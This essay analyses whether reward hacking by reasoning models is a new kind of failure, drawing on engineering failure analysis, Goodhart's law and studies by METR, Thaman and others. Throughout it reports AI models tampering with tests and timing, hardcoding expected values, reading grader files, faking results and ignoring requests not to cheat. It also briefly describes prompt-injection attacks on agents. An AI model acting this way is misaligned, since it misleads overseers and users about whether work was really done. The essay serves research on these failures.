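# When an AI failure counts as new in kind and when it is a stronger form of an earlier one

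## The question and the behaviour it concerns

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not intend. Many of the best-documented cases come from programming. In March 2025, OpenAI described a training run in which a model had to edit collections of half-finished code until every unit test passed (a short program that runs one piece of code and checks the result). One collection had several faults left over from a reorganisation. When the model ran into an error involving Pandas, a common library for handling data, it wrote a dummy version of Pandas to get the tests to pass. It then replaced 19 more files with dummies, until all the tests passed. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (Nishimura-Gasparian, 2025) describes this case and a more blatant one, in which OpenAI's o3 model had to make a calculation on a graphics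 chip run faster and instead tampered with the time measurements that decided its score. Changing the tests or the scoring code instead of doing the task is called test tampering.

Developers had already seen a similar failure in sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to tell users what they want to hear because training rewarded approval. One can see a coding model that fakes its way past the tests as a stronger form of this failure, in which the model satisfies a test suite instead of a user. One can also see it as a new kind of failure, since the coding model alters the user's files and isn't flattering anyone. Both readings are defensible, and the choice between them depends on what one compares: what the two systems did, what in their training led to it, whether anyone had foreseen it, or what it took to notice.

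### How the training works

Both failures come from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually does more of whatever brought high rewards. The designers have a goal in mind, but the reward usually measures a proxy, something easier to count. Nishimura-Gasparian defines reward hacking as actions that do well by the proxy and badly by the goal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the same thing *specification gaming*, in a post of that title from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

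Nobody can write down a formula for a good conversation, so developers rely on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. In a 2017 experiment with this method, people watched short clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which came closer to grasping an object. They saw the scene from only one camera angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Sycophancy is the same problem in text. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, count it as reward hacking because a chat model learns to exploit whatever the reward model gets wrong about human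 preferences.

In reasoning training, developers set tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics with a known answer or code with a test suite, and reward the model whenever the check succeeds. Charm has no effect on a test suite, but the suite checks only what its author thought to check. Models trained this way learn to reason at length before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. Developers can read this text, and it sometimes openly describes ways to cheat the check. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints several such lines, including this one from an OpenAI model in training: "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

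### The boat race and what followed

The standard early example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. It describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in Universe, OpenAI's software platform for training agents on games. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough and put the game into an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it kept catching fire, crashed into other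 boats and went the wrong way on the track.

Later writers explain the failure differently. Krakovna and colleagues blame reward shaping, which means giving small rewards along the way because the final goal is reached too rarely to learn from. These rewards do no harm if each equals Φ(new position) − Φ(old position) for some fixed function Φ, because the rewards around any loop then add up to zero (leaving aside any discount for delay). The targets in the lagoon broke this condition by giving a reward on every lap. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising episodes from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) think the layout of the course also mattered. They say the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the lagoon had been absent. Neither explanation requires the agent to have had any notion of cheating,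 since it could learn to circle by trying different actions and having training reinforce those that scored.

After the boat, the examples come from ordinary work instead of games. RLHF led to sycophancy, which OpenAI reported in its own chat models in 2025. Coding agents that year also used special-casing, writing code that returns the expected answers only for the known tests. After Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a training script seven times faster, its further changes broke some numerical tests, so it wrote the expected values into the code. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. According to Rogero, they were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests.

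### What an engineer would write down

Engineers have long described failures using a method called failure mode and effects analysis, which separates several things that the argument over reward hacking tends to treat as one. Analysts break a design into components, list the ways each could fail, and trace each failure upwards to its effect on the whole system. They record the results on a worksheet, with one row for each failure.

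The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defined the vocabulary for American military equipment. A failure mode is "the manner by which a failure is observed". The failure cause is the process or defect behind it, and the failure effect is its consequence for the operation, function or status of the equipment. The standard has a separate entry for the detection mechanism, the means by which an operator or maintenance crew could discover the failure. It calls a failure undetectable if no method would alert the operator. The standard excludes software. The current international standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software and human action in any combination, with separate steps for modes, detection methods, effects and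 causes.

For three of the failures above, a worksheet might look like this.

| Failure | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race, 2016 | The boat circles a lagoon and never finishes | The score pays for targets, and the targets reappear | A record score and no finished race | Someone watches the boat |
| Sycophantic chat model | The model tells users what they want to hear | The reward model rates agreeable answers too highly | Users trust bad answers | Someone checks the answers against the facts |
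| Coding agent, 2025 | The agent swaps files for dummies until the tests pass | The reward depends on the tests passing | Broken code looks repaired | Someone reads the changed files or the chain of thought |

Four possible criteria for novelty each use a different part of this form. Under the behaviour criterion, which compares failure modes, a failure is new if no earlier system did the same observable thing. Under the mechanism criterion, which compares causes, it is new if a different causal process produces it. Under the detection criterion, which uses the last column, it is new if the tools that caught earlier failures miss it.

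The prediction criterion treats a failure as new if no theory stated beforehand predicted it. This amounts to checking whether the worksheet had a row for the failure before it happened, whereas the other criteria compare columns. Engineers know that rows are easily left out. NASA's guidance on applying the method to software lists two such drawbacks, an incomplete list of failure modes and a heavy dependence on the analyst's knowledge.

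The effect column therefore has no criterion. When the same failure does more damage, most people would call it worse but not new. Severity still tends to influence claims of novelty, partly because people look more closely at a failure that costs someone money than at one in a video game.

We can now apply the form to the opening question. A chat model that flatters and a coding agent that guts a repository have different failure modes, unless one describes both as giving the checker whatever it accepts. Both failures are caused by rewards that are proxies, but the chat model's proxy is a learned imitation of human taste and the coding agent's is a program. Detection also differs, because a reader of the conversation can spot flattery, whereas the agent's report that all tests pass can omit the 19 dummy files. People will call the coding failure new if they compare only the failure modes,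 and old if they look for a faulty proxy behind each failure.

The columns are also less separate than they look. IEC's *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006), the previous edition of the standard, explains that the effect of a failure at one level of a system can become the cause of a failure at the next level up. Someone inspecting a repository would see dummy files as the failure, while a company that ships the code would see them as the cause of a crash. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a "behaviour" or a "mechanism" is new simply because they are working at different levels. Even engineering glossaries sometimes mix the categories. A definition of failure mode that NASA borrows for software includes "the type of defect contributing to failure", which the Department of Defense would have entered under cause.

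### Who says it is new, and who says it is not

Nishimura-Gasparian argues that recent reward hacks are new because they come about differently. Older ones were mostly accidents, in which a narrow system stumbled on an exploit while exploring. Recent models often reason about how someone will evaluate them and then use the exploit on purpose. Nishimura-Gasparian adds that, in the author's experience, reasoning models "appear to exhibit distinct misalignment patterns", such as a tendency of OpenAI's reasoning models to double down on mistakes, and that reward hacking may be another.

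The post offers two explanations. One is that more reinforcement learning may have taught models habits that earlier chat models lacked, such as persistence and attention to how the grading works, which would be a change in cause. The other is that models have become more capable. Many of the hacks in the post would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024, even one inclined to try them. If earlier models lacked only the skill, the failure is a stronger form of an old one. Nishimura-Gasparian proposes testing a reasoning model against the model it was built from (DeepSeek's R1 against its V3, for instance), which would help tell the explanations apart, but had only initial investigations to draw on.

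Çağatan and Zhao write, with less caution, that reasoning models "introduce new, subtler forms of reward hacking" that differ from those of RLHF, with more complex behaviour and more severe consequences. They make this claim in their introduction and base it on other people's papers. The severity of the consequences does not by itself determine whether a failure is new in kind. Their own experiments revisit a set of small grid worlds that researchers devised in 2017 to test the safety of game-playing agents. Çağatan and Zhao turned these into text and let language models play without any training on the task or any description of what earned reward.

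One of those worlds is a small version of the boat race. In it, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow tile to collect reward and stepped back, even as it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. This movement resembles the 2016 boat's circling in the lagoon, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence that an old failure has come back. The boat outscored human players by circling, whereas GPT-5-mini averaged about 9 points of visible reward where roughly 50 were possible. A Qwen reasoning model from Alibaba, which drove proper laps, averaged 24. Because GPT-5-mini did badly even by the proxy, its loop is hardly reward hacking on a strict reading of the definition. The loops also developed differently, since the 2016 agent learned its circle over a long course of training on the game and GPT-5-mini had no such training.

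Other writers treat these failures as one continuous history. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, describes a progression "from straightforward exploits, to deliberate cheating, to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks". The boat is among the early examples, and Hugging Face is at the end. Dharna and colleagues argue that the failure modes of older reinforcement learning "do not disappear" in today's large models, and that the models' new capabilities can make those failures much stronger.

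Rogero and Nishimura-Gasparian disagree less about the facts than their headlines suggest. Both think that simple algorithms found their exploits more or less by accident and that many of this year's cases look premeditated. Nishimura-Gasparian takes that shift as a sign of something distinct, while Rogero takes it as the next step in a progression. Whether the behaviour counts as new depends partly on how broadly it is defined. Rogero's definition is broad enough to include a 2018 program for diagnosing pneumonia that involved no reinforcement learning and had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients. Under a definition that broad, hardly any failure could count as new.

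The label matters because of how companies release AI. Under iterative deployment, they release successively stronger models and correct each one based on how the last one failed, which helps only to the extent that earlier failures are informative about later ones. (Some researchers object that alignment must work the first time an AI could succeed in taking over, because nobody could learn from that failure.) Engineers face a similar problem when they reuse a worksheet from one generation of a product for the next. The IEC recommends doing so, provided the repeated design faces the same use and stresses as before; new operating conditions may require an entirely new analysis. A chat model that answers questions and an agent that runs commands on a company's servers do not obviously meet that condition, so anyone who wants to treat the chat model's failures as warnings about the agent has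 to show what carries over.

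## Whether the behaviour had been seen before

The behaviour criterion seems the easiest of the four to apply. An investigator describes what the system did, searches the record of earlier systems for the same behaviour, and calls the failure new if nothing matches. The search requires no access to the model's training and no theory of why the model acted as it did.

Whether a behaviour has been seen before can depend on how it is described. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had decoded the answer key of BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. No earlier system is known to have decoded a benchmark's answer key, but there are many earlier cases of systems gaming a score. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives examples of reinforcement-learning agents that exploited bugs in their training environments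 and of RLHF-trained language models whose text got high scores from the reward model but not from human raters.

A description between these two, "takes the answer from the grading materials instead of working it out", matches a case from the year before. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models handle long technical tasks on their own, reported the case in a June 2025 post, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the running scoring software for the correct answer, which the software had already calculated, and returned that.

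The criterion doesn't settle how specifically to describe a failure. Every failure is new if described in enough detail (no earlier model had replaced the same 19 files with dummies), and none is new if the description is broad enough. One sensible choice is a description for which a single precaution would work against every failure that fits it. Keeping the grading materials out of the model's reach would have stopped both o3 and Claude, so "takes the answer from the grading materials" is a useful category. No single precaution covers both a boat circling in a lagoon and a flattering chatbot, so "games the score" is too broad to help anyone prepare for the next model.

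### Microsoft's novel and existing failures

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, applied a version of this criterion to AI agents. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), a failure mode is novel if it is "unique to agentic AI" and nobody has seen it in generative AI systems that are not agents. Existing failure modes have appeared in other AI systems but matter more in agents because they are more likely or more damaging there. In the whitepaper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues explain that the team identified ten novel and 17 existing modes through a failure mode and effects analysis. The novel modes include agent impersonation. The existing ones include hallucination and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious content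 in what an agent stores for later.

Under the first half of the rule, an agent's failure is novel if it has not been seen in non-agentic generative systems, mainly chatbots. Under the second half, it is existing if it has been seen in any other AI system. The CoastRunners boat was an agent and generated no text, so it counts only as a match under the second half. If a coding agent repeated the boat's trick and no chatbot had ever done so, the failure would be both novel and existing.

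The 2025 list has no entry for reward hacking. Bryan and colleagues left out failures that agents inherit from their underlying models, unless working as an agent adds something new. They may therefore have seen nothing new in reward hacking, or they may not have considered it because they were concerned largely with attackers. The nearest item is "agent misalignment", in which an agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator did not want, but they class this as an effect of failures rather than a failure mode.

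A year later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories. Some describe attacks that previously had no target, such as malicious instructions hidden in the plain-language tool descriptions that agents download. Others come from reorganising the existing list. In goal hijacking, for example, an attacker's instructions look like part of the task and quietly replace the agent's goal. The 2025 list covered this under "agent compromise", but Microsoft gave it its own category because the older entry did not properly distinguish the means of an attack from its aim.

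Another new entry, the disclosure of an agent's internal workings, already existed in chatbots as prompt leakage. The act is much the same, but the harm is different. Microsoft considers prompt leakage mostly a risk to reputation in a chatbot, whereas in an agent the same information helps an attacker plan the next step. The later list has seven more entries than the one from a year earlier, but part of that increase came from finer description rather than from new failures.

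### What earlier models did

Several groups have now counted cases of reward hacking in language models. Before o3's release, METR tested it on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems, and HCAST, a larger and more varied collection of software tasks. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs and 8 of 1,087 HCAST runs. All 39 RE-Bench cases came from three tasks. In one of these tasks, o3 hacked in all 21 runs, for example by computing the answer in advance and storing it so that its script appeared to run very fast.

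METR also found five cases in an older chat model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), while comparing two ways of looking for them. One was to inspect runs with suspiciously high scores, and the other was to have a second model flag suspicious transcripts for a person to read. Both methods found the same two cases, flagging found two more, and inspecting high scores found the fifth. METR did not report how many runs it had searched, so the rate is unknown. It says that o3 hacks substantially more often than earlier models, but describes this as an impression. Under the behaviour criterion, though, one earlier system that did the same thing is enough to show that the behaviour is not new.

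A narrower description, "hacks after being asked not to", rules out all the game-playing agents, since they couldn't take instructions. METR tested o3 by adding one of four instructions to the task that it always hacked. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to hack. The rate was 80 percent with no added instruction, 80 percent with "Please do not cheat" and 70 percent with "Please do not reward hack". It was 95 percent when the instruction asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. With 20 runs per version, a gap of ten points is only two runs, so no wording made a clear difference. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacking plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

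Later models have taken more notice of such instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden string. When nothing in the prompt forbade cheating, the models tried it on 33.0 percent of tasks, by looking up published solutions or reading files from the test infrastructure. A plain prohibition cut this to 18.6 percent, and a detailed one that threatened automatic failure cut it to 8.5 percent. Some models departed from this pattern. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, tried to cheat on 30.4 percent of tasks without a prohibition, 69.6 percent with the plain one and none with the detailed one. The two studies show that ignoring such a request is not a fixed trait of reasoning models, but because they used different tasks, they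 do not show that models in general have become more obedient since o3.

In a study published in early 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told reasoning models and chat models to win at chess against a strong engine. Reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, manipulated the game without any encouragement, whereas chat models did so only when the researchers nudged them. The chat models therefore provide a match if the behaviour is defined as cheating at chess by manipulating the game, but not if the definition requires the model to do so unprompted.

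That difference depends on the prompts, so their quality matters a great deal. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the chess study and 18 others. Three of the reviewers rated each study "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether an experiment measures the property it claims to measure, content validity is whether it covers the whole of that property, and external validity is whether the results would hold in other settings. They rated the chess study "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" for the other two, and criticised its prompting as questionable and too uniform.

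A 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues is an even older match for test tampering, and Uuk and colleagues gave it "caution" on all three counts. Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do, though in less than 1 percent of cases. The behaviour had "been seen before" only if one counts an act that researchers had deliberately created the conditions for.

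Uuk and colleagues call the overall evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the risk but has serious gaps. They warn against reading the term as a low probability. None of the 19 studies scored better than "caution" on external validity.

Their search for studies ended in August 2025, too early to include the broadest comparison so far. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models the same tasks, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through a server's logs. Each model had a command line and access to files. Every task could be solved honestly, but shortcuts were also available, as they are in many public benchmarks. Software logged every command and marked a run as an exploit if the model had, for example, read the grader's private files, changed the checking code or faked an intermediate result. One run used DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek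 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. R1-Zero read the checking script, worked out that the script never opened the model file it was supposed to check, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

Thaman also made harder variants of the tasks, which kept the same shortcuts but raised the median number of tool calls for honest work from 12 to 23. Eight of the 13 models show the range.

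| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder variants | Main exploits on standard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | Reading private files |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | Reading private files, fooling the output check |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | Faking or skipping steps, fooling the output check |
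| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | Faking or skipping steps, tampering |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | Tampering, faking or skipping steps |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | Faking or skipping steps, tampering |

All 13 models exploited more on the harder variants. For the two Claude models that did not exploit the standard variants, the increase was too small to be statistically significant on its own. Even so, not seeing a behaviour on easy tasks is poor evidence that it is absent. GPT-4o exploited about as often on the harder variants as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on the standard ones.

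The last column offers the best behavioural evidence for a difference in kind. The chat models mostly read files they were not meant to read, while o1, o3 and R1-Zero altered the checking or faked the work. But on the most generous reading of Thaman's design, each model made about 275 scored attempts, so a rate of 0.6 to 0.9 percent is two or three runs, too few to show that a chat model would never tamper. Some of the published figures do not fit even that number of attempts, because a single exploit in one family of tasks should come to more than 1 percent, yet the paper reports family rates as low as 0.3 percent. The low rates are best read as "close to zero". A manual check of 50 flagged runs also found three false alarms, all borderline cases of the file-reading that makes up most of the chat models' record.

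### When the rate jumps

Earlier models did hack, though rarely, so claims that hacking by reasoning models is new often rest on how much more often they do it. But the rate can also vary greatly for a single model. In METR's figures, o3 hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suspects this is partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the scoring easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea.

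How often a behaviour is found also depends on what is counted. Earlier audits of the Cybench benchmark found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues, using the same benchmark, found it in 37.1 percent of successful runs. They attribute the gap partly to their wider definition of cheating and partly to testing models without instructing them not to cheat. Newer models may account for some of the rest, but no one can tell how much from the published figures.

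Some jumps in how often a behaviour occurs come from the structure of the task. Thaman linked steps into chains in which each step depended on the ones before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, moderately common in chains of three or four, and rose sharply at five. In all four families of tasks, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against something the model cannot see. Before that, a model can verify its own work. Thaman calls the rise a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing, but he proposes that this change in the tasks causes it.

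The term has an older use in this field, for jumps that come from the agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings: highway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. With five of the nine, more capable agents did worse on the true goal. With four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly once the agent passed a certain size.

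In the clearest case Pan and colleagues describe, the agent controlled a car joining a busy highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. Smaller networks merged the car and slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones kept it stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination. Pan and colleagues warn that such shifts come with little notice, so extrapolating from visible trends will miss some of them.

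The stopped car is a new failure by the behaviour criterion, because the smaller networks did nothing like it. Yet only the size of the network had changed, not the reward or the training algorithm. An agent's behaviour can therefore change suddenly even when the flaw it exploits stays the same.

A dispute that began in the same year concerned whether such jumps in language models are real. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, for example, small models got almost every sum wrong, and scores climbed steeply beyond a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had produced many of these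 jumps. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly with size.

The same reasoning applies to hacks. Suppose a hack takes ten steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failed step ruins the whole hack. The hack then succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Success at each step | Success of the whole hack | Expected successes in 128 attempts |
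|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.8 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 13.7 |
| 90% | 35% | 45 |

The success rate at each step less than doubles from the top of this table to the bottom, while the success rate of the whole hack rises by a factor of more than 350. Evaluators who watched 128 attempts by the weakest model would have an 88 percent chance of seeing no successful hack. If they then watched the same number of attempts by the strongest model, they would see about 45 successful hacks and might well report a new behaviour.

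Each side of the dispute is partly right about such a case. The skill grew smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but the harm arrives late and fast because a hack that fails at the ninth step earns nothing. The remedy is to count failed attempts too. METR did this for the three RE-Bench tasks on which high scores had revealed hacking. It read every run and found far more hacks, since many attempts had failed and so had not produced high scores.

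In Pan and colleagues' highway experiment, performance dropped suddenly because the larger networks had found a different way of driving that earned more reward. The arithmetic does not explain the drop, because stopping a car takes no chain of difficult steps and a small network could have done it. All-or-nothing scoring does not explain it either, because commute time is a continuous measure. Some failures appear suddenly because of how they are scored and others because the agent behaves differently, and a graph of the failure rate alone does not show which.

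### Unable or unwilling

If no earlier case is on record, earlier models may have been unable to perform the act, or they may have been able to but not done it. An early chat model with no access to files could not have tampered with a test suite, so the fact that it never did is not evidence of restraint. A model may also lack the skill, as Nishimura-Gasparian argues about models from before 2024. In one of METR's examples, o3 redefined what "equal" meant in the scoring program, so that any answer it gave would count as equal to the right one. Older models may well have been unable to do that.

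Other hacks need very little skill. In one of Thaman's log-tracing tasks, solving the task honestly took about eight tool calls. o3 used two, one to list the files and one to copy the answers from one of the grader's files. GPT-4o completed 79.5 percent of Thaman's standard tasks, so it could certainly have copied a file. Its low exploit rate must have another explanation, perhaps that it did not look for shortcuts or did not take the ones it saw. The chess study separates skill from inclination more clearly. A nudge does not teach a model how to cheat, so if the chat models cheated once the researchers had nudged them, they already had the skill.

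DeepSeek's R1 is harder to classify. Of the 22 models that Kouremetis and colleagues tested, it was the only one that never tried to cheat under any of the three prompts, but it also passed at most one of the 23 challenges under each. Weakness at the challenges does not fully explain why R1 never tried to cheat, because searching the web for a published solution is not difficult, and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only three challenges when cheating was not prohibited yet still tried to cheat on more than half. R1 may have been unwilling to cheat, or it may have been too poor at using the tools to attempt it.

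R1's behaviour in other tests makes it less likely that it was unwilling to cheat. Palisade had seen R1 cheat at chess without encouragement, and the related model R1-Zero has the highest exploit rate in Thaman's study. Someone who searched only the capture-the-flag results would find no cheating by R1 and might call cheating by the next DeepSeek model a new behaviour.

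## Whether the same mechanism produces it

To explain why R1 cheated at chess but not at capture-the-flag, researchers would have to examine its training or what happens inside the model when it runs, because a record of its behaviour doesn't reveal the cause. Since the mechanism criterion compares causes, a failure can be new or old regardless of how familiar it looks.

Applying this criterion requires choosing how specifically to describe a cause. Flattery and test tampering can both be traced to a faulty proxy, but the proxy is a learned reward model in the first case and a test suite in the second. In more detail, one model may be repeating an action that training reinforced, while another works out during the task what will score. All of these descriptions are true, but whether test tampering counts as new depends on which one is used.

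Philosophers and biologists have also had trouble using mechanisms to classify things. Scientists often split a category when they find that more than one mechanism produces its members. In *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009), the philosopher Carl Craver argued that mechanisms don't provide a neutral basis for classification, because whether two mechanisms are of the same type depends partly on convention. In biology, Gerd Müller and Günter Wagner proposed in 1991 that a body part is an evolutionary novelty if it corresponds to no part of the ancestor and to no other part of the same animal. Beetle horns seem to qualify, yet some of the genes that control their development also help form the beetle's legs.

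### Optimising against a fallible evaluator

At the most general level, sycophancy and test tampering have the same mechanism. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) takes this view and, like Çağatan and Zhao, counts sycophancy as reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this mechanism behaves as optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model's scores as the true reward instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then optimised language models against those smaller reward models.

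The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The larger n is, the less the chosen answers resemble the model's usual output. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, puts a number on this change. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues call its square root d and found that

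true reward = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants that depend on the small reward model, and the starting model has a true reward of zero. The part ad is the improvement that comes from following a mostly accurate evaluator. The part bd² is the damage from following its mistakes, and it grows faster. The true reward therefore peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the numbers are as follows.

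| Distance d | Improvement (ad) | Damage (bd²) | True reward | Answers sampled (n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | about 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | about 22,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | about 200 billion |
| 7 | 7 | 4.9 | 2.1 | about 5 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | about 7 × 10⁴³ |

The model earns the same true reward at d = 3 and d = 7, but more optimisation would raise that reward at d = 3 and lower it at d = 7. The process is the same at both points. A developer who had seen only models below d = 5 would have good evidence that training on this evaluator works, and might suspect a new cause when the next model got worse.

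The constants in this table make the arithmetic easy, but they are unrealistic for best-of-n because they would require sampling 200 billion answers to a question. Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. The true reward peaks within that range only if b is more than about a sixth of a. They chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, so the longer run tested it, and it predicted those results well.

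Reinforcement learning gave a different curve, d(a − b log d), and moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain. These differences might suggest a second mechanism, but the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the small reward model's score instead of against d. Whether two processes look the same therefore depends partly on the choice of horizontal axis.

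The curve also appears in some newer methods that train the language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve, when GPT-4's preferences are used in place of the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites this finding along with that of Gao and colleagues as another case of a rise followed by a decline.

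Researchers have measured the coarse mechanism in several forms. But like the broadest descriptions of behaviour, it is too general to help classify failures, because every case of reward hacking would count as old if we used it.

### When a minor factor takes over

Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* describes a 1977 study in which Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker examined 143 structural accidents. In several famous collapses, designers had built larger and larger versions of an established type of bridge until a factor that had mattered little in the early ones caused a failure. The damage term in the table behaves the same way. It is a tenth of the improvement at d = 1 and cancels the improvement at d = 10.

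The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940, is the best-known example. Designers in the 1850s knew from failures going back to 1818 that wind could destroy a suspension bridge, so they added trusses to stiffen the deck. The trusses worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left the trusses out. Tacoma Narrows had none, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge of 1931. It was also more than twice as long relative to its width as the George Washington Bridge. The investigators still concluded that the design followed the accepted practice of the time.

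Sibly and Walker blamed such accidents on "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", although wind already moved light decks in the same way and only the importance of this effect relative to everything else had changed. London's Millennium Bridge, which closed soon after it opened in 2000, is a similar case. Its designers had assumed that pedestrians push down on a bridge but not sideways. Each step does push slightly sideways, and on that bridge these small forces dominated the structure's response. According to the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006), the bridge revealed a "previously unacknowledged failure mode", although people had always walked that way.

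These engineers used "new" to mean that a different factor had become dominant. This also makes sense for reward hacking. Weak models also faced tests with loopholes, but the loopholes made little difference as long as solving the task was the easier way to score.

The bridge study cannot show how often growth in scale exposes a hidden factor. As American Scientist notes, Sibly's doctoral research dealt mainly with failures that came from stretching existing designs to fit new situations, so the choice of cases partly produced the pattern. The pattern has also been a poor guide to which bridges would fail. In the 1990s engineers considered cable-stayed bridges the most likely type to fail around 2000, but none had failed by the time Brady wrote.

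### How the proxy and the goal come apart

A finer description of the mechanism specifies how a measure fails to track the thing it stands for. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the true reward plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Gao and colleagues show that when the true reward and the noise are normally distributed, the share of any gain in the proxy that is real equals the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, half the gain is real. The true reward still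 rises whenever the proxy does, so this variant alone cannot explain a decline in the true reward.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system into unusual conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think this variant causes most of the damage shown in their curves. *Embedded Agency* adds that it is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because it involves a sharp change as a system is scaled up.

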